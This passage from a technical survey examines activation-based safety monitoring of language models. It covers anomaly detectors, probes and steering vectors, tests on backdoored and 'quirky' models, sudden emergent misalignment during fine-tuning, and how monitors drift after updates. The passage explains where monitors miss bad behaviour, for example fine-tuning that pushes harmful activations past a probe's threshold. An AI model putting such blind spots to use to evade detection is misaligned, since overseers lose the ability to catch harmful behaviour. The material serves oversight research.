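There seem to be no published interpolation experiments on a model before and after latent adversarial training, so how the training changes plateaus is unknown. The behaviour is consistent with several possibilities. The boundary could move outwards until it lies just beyond ε, as in the sigmoid example with a radius of 0.6. The existing plateau could become slightly flatter while the boundary barely moves, as with a radius of 0.3. The harmful region could also disappear, so that the model refuses on both sides.

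Training could also lower the loss just by scaling up the activations. If the layers before the perturbation made all activations twice as long, normalisation in later layers would cancel most of the change on ordinary inputs. A perturbation of fixed length ε would then have about half its former effect, so the training loss would fall. But attacks through the prompt would also move the activation twice as far, so the model would be no safer against them. Comparing activation lengths before and after training would be an easy way to check for this.

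After latent adversarial training, the model refuses some harmless requests it used to answer, so the boundary between answering and refusing has moved for some real prompts. The perturbations may not have caused the shift, because the same training also teaches refusal directly. Testing whether they did would require a matched model trained on the same refusal data without perturbations.

Evidence from unlearning suggests that the harmful region usually survives in some form. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. This restored on average 75 percent of the lost performance in models trained without latent perturbations and 60 percent in models trained with them, so the perturbations made the knowledge harder to recover but left most of it in place.

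## What anomaly detectors assume about activations

Latent adversarial training is meant to remove failures before anyone uses the model, and anomaly detection is meant to catch the failures that remain as they happen. Unlike a supervised probe, an anomaly detector needs no examples of the bad behaviour, only cases that the overseers trust. But it relies on the assumption that a model's activations move away from the trusted ones when the model starts doing something different.

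### Fitting a cloud to trusted cases

The overseers estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ from one activation per trusted case, all from the same layer. They raise an alarm if the Mahalanobis distance D of a new activation h exceeds a threshold, such as the value that only 1 percent of held-out trusted cases exceed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) still uses this detector as a baseline for language models.

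Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the distance in a form that is easier to interpret than the matrix formula given earlier. Let λᵢ be the variance of the trusted activations along the i-th principal axis of the cloud, and yᵢ the new activation's displacement from the mean along that axis. Then

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

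Each term is a displacement divided by the data's spread, √λᵢ, then squared. The formula does not depend on what the later layers do with the activation.

Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. With 300 trusted cases in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in nearly 3,800 directions, so the formula for D divides by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. This constant determines how sensitive the detector is in directions where the trusted data didn't vary. If it is 0.01, a step of 0.5 in such a direction counts as 5 spreads, but if it is 0.04, the step counts as only 2.5.

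The Mahalanobis distance also treats the trusted activations as a single cloud. Suppose they form two clusters, at −10 and 10 along a line, each with a spread of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall spread is about 10. An activation at 0 then has a distance of zero, the lowest possible score, although no trusted activations are near it. If the clusters sat on separate plateaus, the detector would give its lowest score to a point halfway between them.

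The local outlier factor drops the assumption of a single cloud. It finds the k trusted activations closest to the new one and takes the inverse of their average distance as the local density. It does the same around each of those neighbours and then compares the results:

LOF(h) = (average density around the neighbours of h) / (density around h)

The full definition also prevents very small distances from distorting the densities. A score near 1 is ordinary. If the activation at 0 is 8 units from its nearest neighbours, and they are 0.1 from theirs, it scores about 80. The method works with any number of clusters, but it usually relies on plain distance, so directions that vary a lot for irrelevant reasons can dominate the score.

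### How a large shift gets lost

In thousands of dimensions, ordinary variation can hide a large shift. If trusted activations follow a d-dimensional normal distribution, the squared distance D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 4,096 dimensions, ordinary activations have a distance of about 64, give or take 0.7. If bad behaviour shifts the activation by 5 standard deviations along one direction, the typical distance rises only to √(4,096 + 25), or 64.2.

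For a shift of s spreads, the detector's AUROC is approximately

Φ( s² / √(4d + 4s²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.58 for a shift of 5 spreads and more than 0.99 for a shift of 20. A linear probe that knew the right direction would score above 0.999 on the smaller shift. The Mahalanobis detector could also reach about 0.95 on it if it had only 32 dimensions to consider. Most of the loss therefore comes from adding up thousands of irrelevant directions, and it would occur even in a perfectly smooth network.

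*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) measured this loss in four image classifiers. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful principal components raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those components required examples of the outliers, and components that helped detect one kind of outlier made detection worse for others.

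Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs as anomalies. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped, and no measure of distance can separate overlapping activations. Language models learn much more varied features, so such complete overlap is probably rarer in them.

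A bell curve can describe activations poorly. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in several image models, the lengths of activations vary far more than a fitted bell curve predicts. Short activations tend to get low anomaly scores whether or not they are normal, which explains why detectors often miss simple images such as a plain black square. Rescaling every activation to length 1 before fitting the bell curve consistently improved detection across 44 models.

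### The premise that distance tracks behaviour

In research on uncertainty in neural networks, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) explicitly states a version of the detectors' premise. It says that a classifier should become less certain as an input gets further from its training data, and calls this property distance awareness. The distance has to reflect meaning, so two sentences that share most of their words but mean different things should count as far apart.

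For activations to preserve such a distance, the layers that produce them must satisfy a two-sided Lipschitz bound,

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

where d is the distance between inputs, h(x) is the activation for input x, and both constants are positive. The upper bound is the bounded sensitivity discussed earlier. It prevents a meaningless change in the input from moving the activation a long way, which could cause a false alarm. The lower bound prevents the network from giving very different inputs almost the same activation, which could cause a miss. Researchers call this failure feature collapse.

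Liu and colleagues built a method called SNGP around this bound. It limits how much each layer can stretch differences, and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. If the part that a residual layer adds has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the layer can shrink a difference to no less than 1 − α times its size and stretch it to at most 1 + α times. Over n layers,

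L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

With 12 layers and α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 0.28 times or grow to 3.1 times their original size. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.0002 to 130 times, which is too wide for the guarantee to be useful.

SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs better than other methods that use a single network, including in tests with the language model BERT. Liu and colleagues consider strictly preserving distance impossible and probably undesirable. A network usually has to discard information, and a very tight bound leaves each layer little room to change its input, so they relax the bound in practice. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, describes its limit on α as a sufficient but not necessary condition for the two-sided bound.

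Other methods pursue the same goal differently. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) describes DUQ, which penalises gradients that are too large or too small. DDU fits Gaussians to the activations after training, much as a Mahalanobis detector does. But as Müller and Hein point out, such methods also change how the network is trained. People who run anomaly detectors on ordinary language models usually don't make these training changes and hope that the distances are meaningful anyway.

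Even if a network satisfied the two-sided bound, the bound would only connect inputs to activations. A detector of bad behaviour also needs a connection between activations and outputs, which plateaus and sharp boundaries both weaken. Plateaus may also cause a form of feature collapse, because layers that pull activations back towards a plateau could erase the trace of an unusual input before it reaches a detector at a later layer.

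### A false alarm and a miss

Two axes are enough to show both kinds of error. Let trusted activations have a mean of zero, a spread of 1 along the wide axis a and a spread of 0.1 along the narrow axis b. Then

D² = a² + (b/0.1)²

and the detector raises an alarm when D exceeds 4. Let the probability of bad behaviour be sigmoid(40(a − 2.5)), which is flat except for a sharp boundary at a = 2.5.

| Shift from the mean | Distance D | Alarm | Probability of bad behaviour |
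|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 along the narrow axis | 5 | Yes | Almost 0 |
| 3 along the wide axis | 3 | No | Almost 1 |

The detector flags the small shift, which leaves the output on its plateau, and misses the larger one, which crosses the boundary. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to catch the bad behaviour also flags the harmless shift. Weighting the axes by the output's slope at the mean wouldn't help in practice, because the slope there is nearly zero in both directions.

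The overseers could still find the boundary by checking the model's output on every trusted case. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, about 0.6 percent of them, or roughly two out of 300, lie beyond the boundary. The check might reveal these two, but the distance doesn't use those outputs.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found a similar mismatch in an image classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A linear classifier using only the nine axes with the greatest variance was 94.1 percent accurate, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503 axes, it was 20.5 percent accurate, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But the Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar images, in this case photographs of house numbers, better with those 503 axes (AUROC 0.94, the same as with all 512) than with the top nine (0.88).

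The detector therefore works mainly with directions that the classifier hardly uses. This can help when the input itself is strange. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how an activation changes from one layer to the next, and likewise finds the most telling anomalies in dimensions that normally vary little. But a detector that is sensitive to strange inputs may still miss bad behaviour on an input that looks familiar.

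### Tests on quirky models

Researchers have tested the premise on "quirky" models, which they deliberately train to give wrong answers in a marked context. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced these models, fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the faulty rule treats a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

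The detector was trained only on easy Alice questions and then had to distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones. Its input was a short list of probe outputs, one per layer, so it avoided most of the problem with irrelevant directions. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the probe type. It did worst on capitals, science questions and authors, where the models' behaviour differed little between the two names.

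The trusted data behind these results never contained the name Bob, so the detector could have been reacting to an unfamiliar name rather than to the faulty rule. In 2025, Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted cases contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases contained twelve other names of each type. With Mistral 7B, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

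They fitted detectors to the raw activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, among other features. On average, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, while the local outlier factor reached 0.846 and 0.762. The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows AUROCs for scores combined across layers, and a dagger marks cases where the model had not properly learned to behave differently for the two characters:

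| Task | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, local outlier factor | Mistral, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00† |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.92 | – |
| Populations of cities | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.52† | 0.58† | 0.85 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.53† | 0.56† | 0.51 |
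| Sentiment of reviews | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Science questions | 0.37† | 0.57† | 0.62 |

Llama's averages include three tasks with little or no anomalous behaviour to detect. Without those tasks, the averages are 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.84 for the local outlier factor, about as good as Mistral's.

Both errors from the two-axis example seem to occur here. Llama behaved differently for the two characters on populations and sentiment, but the detectors performed close to chance. On modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same for both characters, yet the local outlier factor separated them almost perfectly. The activations must have differed in some way that had little effect on the answers, perhaps because the model had learned which names belong together.

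The science questions were also flawed, because the right answer was "true" in more than 99 percent of the trusted cases and "false" in more than 99 percent of the test cases. Even normal test cases therefore differed systematically from the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues kept this task to test how detectors perform under such a shift. Llama's AUROC of 0.37 means the Mahalanobis distance ranked normal cases as more anomalous than quirky ones more often than not.

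Dropping the assumption of a single cloud made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. A better predictor of success was how far apart the two characters' activations were, which Johnston and colleagues measured as

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / (total variance of the activations)

No Mahalanobis detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The earlier formula for high dimensions predicts roughly this range. If 4,096 dimensions all have the same standard deviation, an S of 0.01 is a shift of 6.4 standard deviations and gives an AUROC of about 0.63, while an S of 0.1 is a shift of 20 and gives more than 0.99. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that noise from irrelevant directions causes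 many of the failures.

Detectors that could also use unlabelled test data did better, which supports this explanation. One of them gives extra weight to the directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, and it reached 0.79 on Llama's sentiment task. But this approach works only after some anomalies have occurred, so it can't be relied on to catch the first one.

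### The same behaviour behind two triggers

Backdoored models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the bad behaviour the same and change only what triggers it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-2-2B to reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The trigger was a special tag in the prompt for one version and a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer for the other. Both models produced the sentence almost every time the trigger was present and almost never otherwise.

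The Mahalanobis distance detected the tag with an AUROC of 0.943 but the biography with only 0.554. The output was the same hostile sentence in both cases, so the size of the change in behaviour can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that no trusted prompt contained the tag, while the trusted prompts in the biography version already described people with many different jobs. A software engineer's biography might move the activation along directions in which trusted activations already vary a lot, like the wide axis in the example. Keenan and colleagues attribute the difficulty more generally to the model having to infer the user's job from context, and they didn't test which directions were involved.

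Keenan and colleagues' own method makes about 1,000 small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each case rises and falls, instead of measuring distances between activations. If the model processes a new case in the same way as the trusted ones, the loss on that case should rise and fall with theirs, so a low correlation indicates an anomaly. The method detected both triggers with an AUROC above 0.98. It took about 12 seconds per case, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, so they suggest using a faster detector to decide which cases need the slower check.

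They also warn that attackers have already produced harmful behaviour with activations close to benign ones.

### What the mean and covariance leave out

A Mahalanobis detector uses only the mean and covariance of activations, which limits what it can detect. For any set of activations with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average squared distance D² is exactly d, the number of dimensions, however the activations are otherwise distributed. The artificial activations that Finlayson and colleagues sampled from a Gaussian have the same mean and covariance as natural ones. The two groups therefore have the same average D², up to sampling error, and the detector has little information to tell them apart.

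The model itself responds to them differently. Finlayson and colleagues measured norm growth, the length of an activation after a block of layers divided by its length before:

growth = ‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Natural activations usually grow moderately, while the artificial ones shrink in many layers. A simple threshold on growth separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B. These figures are for the best of the 13 to 15 layers tested in each model, so they somewhat overstate the threshold's performance. In the worst layers, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62.

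The mean and covariance therefore miss structure that affects how the later layers respond, as the barriers between natural activations also indicate. An activation can have an ordinary Mahalanobis distance even though the model processes it unusually. More trusted data would improve the estimates of both statistics but wouldn't add the missing information. A detector could get some of this information by running the next few layers and measuring their response.

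Norm growth may not detect harmful behaviour, because harmful and harmless prompts both produce natural activations, and the norms of both might grow normally. Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations only with artificial ones, which no prompt had produced. Norm growth might be more useful for detecting directly edited activations, but the detector would probably have to measure them soon after the edit, because the artificial activations' growth gradually approached that of natural ones as they passed through more layers.

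## Abrupt changes during training and fine-tuning

Each of the four methods uses values that researchers fit to one version of a model: a probe's weights, a steering vector, a perturbation radius, or the mean and covariance of trusted activations. When developers train the model further, these values stay useful only if a little more training causes only small changes in the activations and in how later layers respond to them.

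### Boundaries sharpen as the model learns

Janiak and colleagues repeated their interpolation experiment on checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B saved at different stages of training. The models came closest to satisfying the smoothness assumptions before training, when their weights were random and the output moved away from its starting point almost in proportion to the change in the activation. The curves became steadily sharper during training, and this levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B model.

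The typical curve could sharpen because new boundaries appear or because existing ones get narrower. The coloured planes described earlier, drawn at five stages between 0 and 2,750 billion training tokens, suggest both happen. Borders between patches of colour narrowed, and in some planes a patch seemed to split in two. The stages are at least 50 billion tokens apart, so the experiment can't show whether any boundary formed suddenly.

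### Sudden misalignment in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is much shorter than the original training, but it can change a model's behaviour within a few steps. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code can make a model harmful in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and matching versions on secure code. Each run took about 40 steps of 128 examples, and they saved a checkpoint every few steps. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

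In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the insecure version scored about as well as the secure one until step 8. The gap then grew sharply and ended at 3.1 points. By step 8 the model had seen about 1,000 examples but had already learned 93 percent of the coding task. A second run with a different random seed also stayed safe until step 8. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so the timing can vary even with the same model and data.

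Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one. "Safe" here means that the gap was not statistically significant, so a slowly growing gap can appear to start abruptly when it becomes significant. This makes the exact onset steps less reliable, but it doesn't explain the sharp rise in DeepSeek.

Stopping fine-tuning early worked well for insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports a fine-tuning run in which no checkpoint was significantly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

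### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

A model's behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt change in its activations. The standard example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts to answer new cases correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of all possible pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 percent, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 percent.

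"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" works out the algorithm that a small transformer learns for modular addition. The trained network places each number on circles and adds by rotation, using five main frequencies. The paper measures the network's loss when only those frequencies are kept and its loss when they are removed. Both losses changed continuously before test accuracy jumped. The network had built the general algorithm gradually while it still relied on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised part.

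A developer who watched only test accuracy would have seen no reason to re-fit a probe during that long build-up, although the internals were changing throughout. The developer could not have used the two measures as a warning either, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished algorithm to define them. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training, then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

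A sharp boundary can also make gradual internal change cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the activation in the sigmoid example starts at x = 0 and each fine-tuning step increases it by 0.025. The chance of bad behaviour then rises from 12 percent after 18 steps to 88 percent after 22. DeepSeek's sudden misalignment could have arisen this way, but Schreiber and Goldstein's alignment scores measure only behaviour, so they can't confirm it.

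### How the metric can create a jump

Sometimes even the behaviour changes gradually, and only the score jumps. Accuracy measures how often the right answer is the most likely one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model could raise the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question and still score zero, if a wrong answer stays slightly more likely. A small further gain could then raise the score to 100 percent.

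Scores that require several parts to be right at once have a similar effect. If a task has k parts and the model gets each one right independently with probability s, it gets them all right with probability sᵏ. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives this rule for exact-match scores. With 20 parts, raising s from 80 to 90 percent raises the score from 1 to 12 percent, and raising s to 99 percent raises the score to 82 percent.

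Too few training runs can also make a gradual trend look abrupt. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks of the same size tended to either learn an addition task or fail at it, depending on the random seed. As size increased, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one network of each size would probably have seen the jump.

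These effects don't explain every sudden change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer, but performance still began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. The alignment score in the DeepSeek run is an average on an 11-point scale, so a pass-or-fail metric probably didn't cause its sharp change.

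### How well old probes read a new version

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. The 2,520 test cases covered four monitoring tasks and six layers. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-ons to the weights caused a drop that large in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

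The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, drops of at least 0.05 occurred in 57 percent of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for the refusal task.

The information itself had mostly survived. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions, fits a map A that turns the new activations back into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result:

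score = w·(A h_new) + c

This repaired all 111 damaged cases in a set of 216. The criterion was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or exceed 0.70. But the personal-information probes, which had degraded most, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that when small models were trained further, probes on them fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A map fitted without labels restored the probes in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had also stretched or sheared.

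*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids part of this problem by training probes on the angles between each activation and the activations of a few hundred fixed example texts, which are also run through the new model. These angles stay the same if training rotates all activations together, but uneven stretching changes them. Such probes lost less performance than standard ones after model updates. They also worked on separately trained models, but with uneven results. For predicting the correct answer, average AUROC went from 0.962 on the original model to 0.959 on others with one set of questions, and from 0.891 to 0.725 with another.

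AUROC can also miss a threshold that no longer works, because it doesn't change when all scores shift equally. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an extreme example, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to lower the score of a fixed harmfulness probe. Within five steps, the activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted towards the safe side, and harmful ones were crossing the probe's threshold. The two groups remained as separable as before, with an AUROC of 0.90 for a fresh probe. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target the probe, but a smaller shift could still make a threshold unreliable without lowering AUROC.

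### How well old steering vectors move a new version

Whether a steering vector still works after fine-tuning depends strongly on the behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on example answers and with the final instruct version. The base model's truth direction worked almost as well in the later versions as their own truth directions did, for both probing and steering. Using the base model's direction instead of their own changed probe accuracy by less than 4 percentage points on all six datasets, and accuracy rose more often than it fell.

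Refusal was very different. Du and colleagues added each version's refusal direction to the instruct model on harmless prompts, then removed it on harmful ones:

| Source of the direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding it | Harmful prompts refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct model | 100% | 1% |
| Intermediate model | 98% | 36% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |

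The base model's direction hardly works at all, probably because the model refuses only 21 percent of harmful prompts and most of the refusal behaviour develops later. The intermediate model's direction is nearly perfect for causing refusals but much weaker for preventing them, so a steering vector needs to be tested for both.

Duan's refusal probes, by contrast, were the most stable of the four kinds. But Duan started from models that had already learned to refuse, and tested whether a probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous. A probe can do this without using the direction that triggers a refusal.

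In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, then moved the vectors between related models. Vectors from base models gave instruct models 55 to 94 percent of the gain that the instruct models got from their own vectors, but transfer in the opposite direction gave only 28 to 38 percent. Vectors from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the matching instruct model worse. They moved the vectors unchanged, so a different steering strength might have recovered some of the loss.

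Nearly all these studies compare a model before and after an update, so they show how far a direction has moved but not whether it moved gradually or in a few jumps.

### What to re-fit, and how often

A fixed schedule can easily miss an abrupt change. For reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends measuring drift in general behaviour every 25 to 50 steps, and drift in the activations at every checkpoint. A run as short as DeepSeek's would have at most one behavioural check, well after the misalignment began. The timing also varied between runs of Qwen, so a schedule based on one run may not suit the next. It is safer to test the fit on every version before relying on it, and on every saved checkpoint if the method has to work during training.

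For a probe, this means checking the threshold as well as AUROC on a small labelled set. If either has drifted, the label-free map is an easy first repair, with retraining as the next step if it fails. Duan's results justify a full check after any fine-tuning but only spot checks after quantization.

Experimenters can recompute the steering vector by running the original contrasting prompts through the new version of the model. They also have to retune the strength and check that the output still makes sense, because the distance to the next boundary may have changed even if the direction hasn't. This matters most for behaviours that the latest training targeted, such as refusal.

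Latent adversarial training is harder to keep up to date because the model changes while the method is running. Trainers could set the perturbation radius as a share of the typical activation length and recompute it at every checkpoint. That would correct for changes in activation length, but not for boundaries that have moved. Finding those would require interpolation tests on a sample of prompts. Later fine-tuning could also undo the robustness, so developers would have to repeat the attacks after each update and retrain the model if too many succeed. There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly a well-chosen radius becomes outdated.

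An anomaly detector needs a new mean and covariance, which the overseers can get by running the trusted cases through the new version. Without them, it may flag nearly every case. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, fine-tuning that moves all activations by 20 spreads along one direction would raise the typical distance from 64 to 67, far above a threshold set to flag 1 percent of cases. Again, no one has measured how often such shifts occur. The overseers also have to check the new version's answers on the trusted cases before re-fitting. If fine-tuning has made some of those answers harmful, the re-fitted detector will treat the harmful behaviour as normal.
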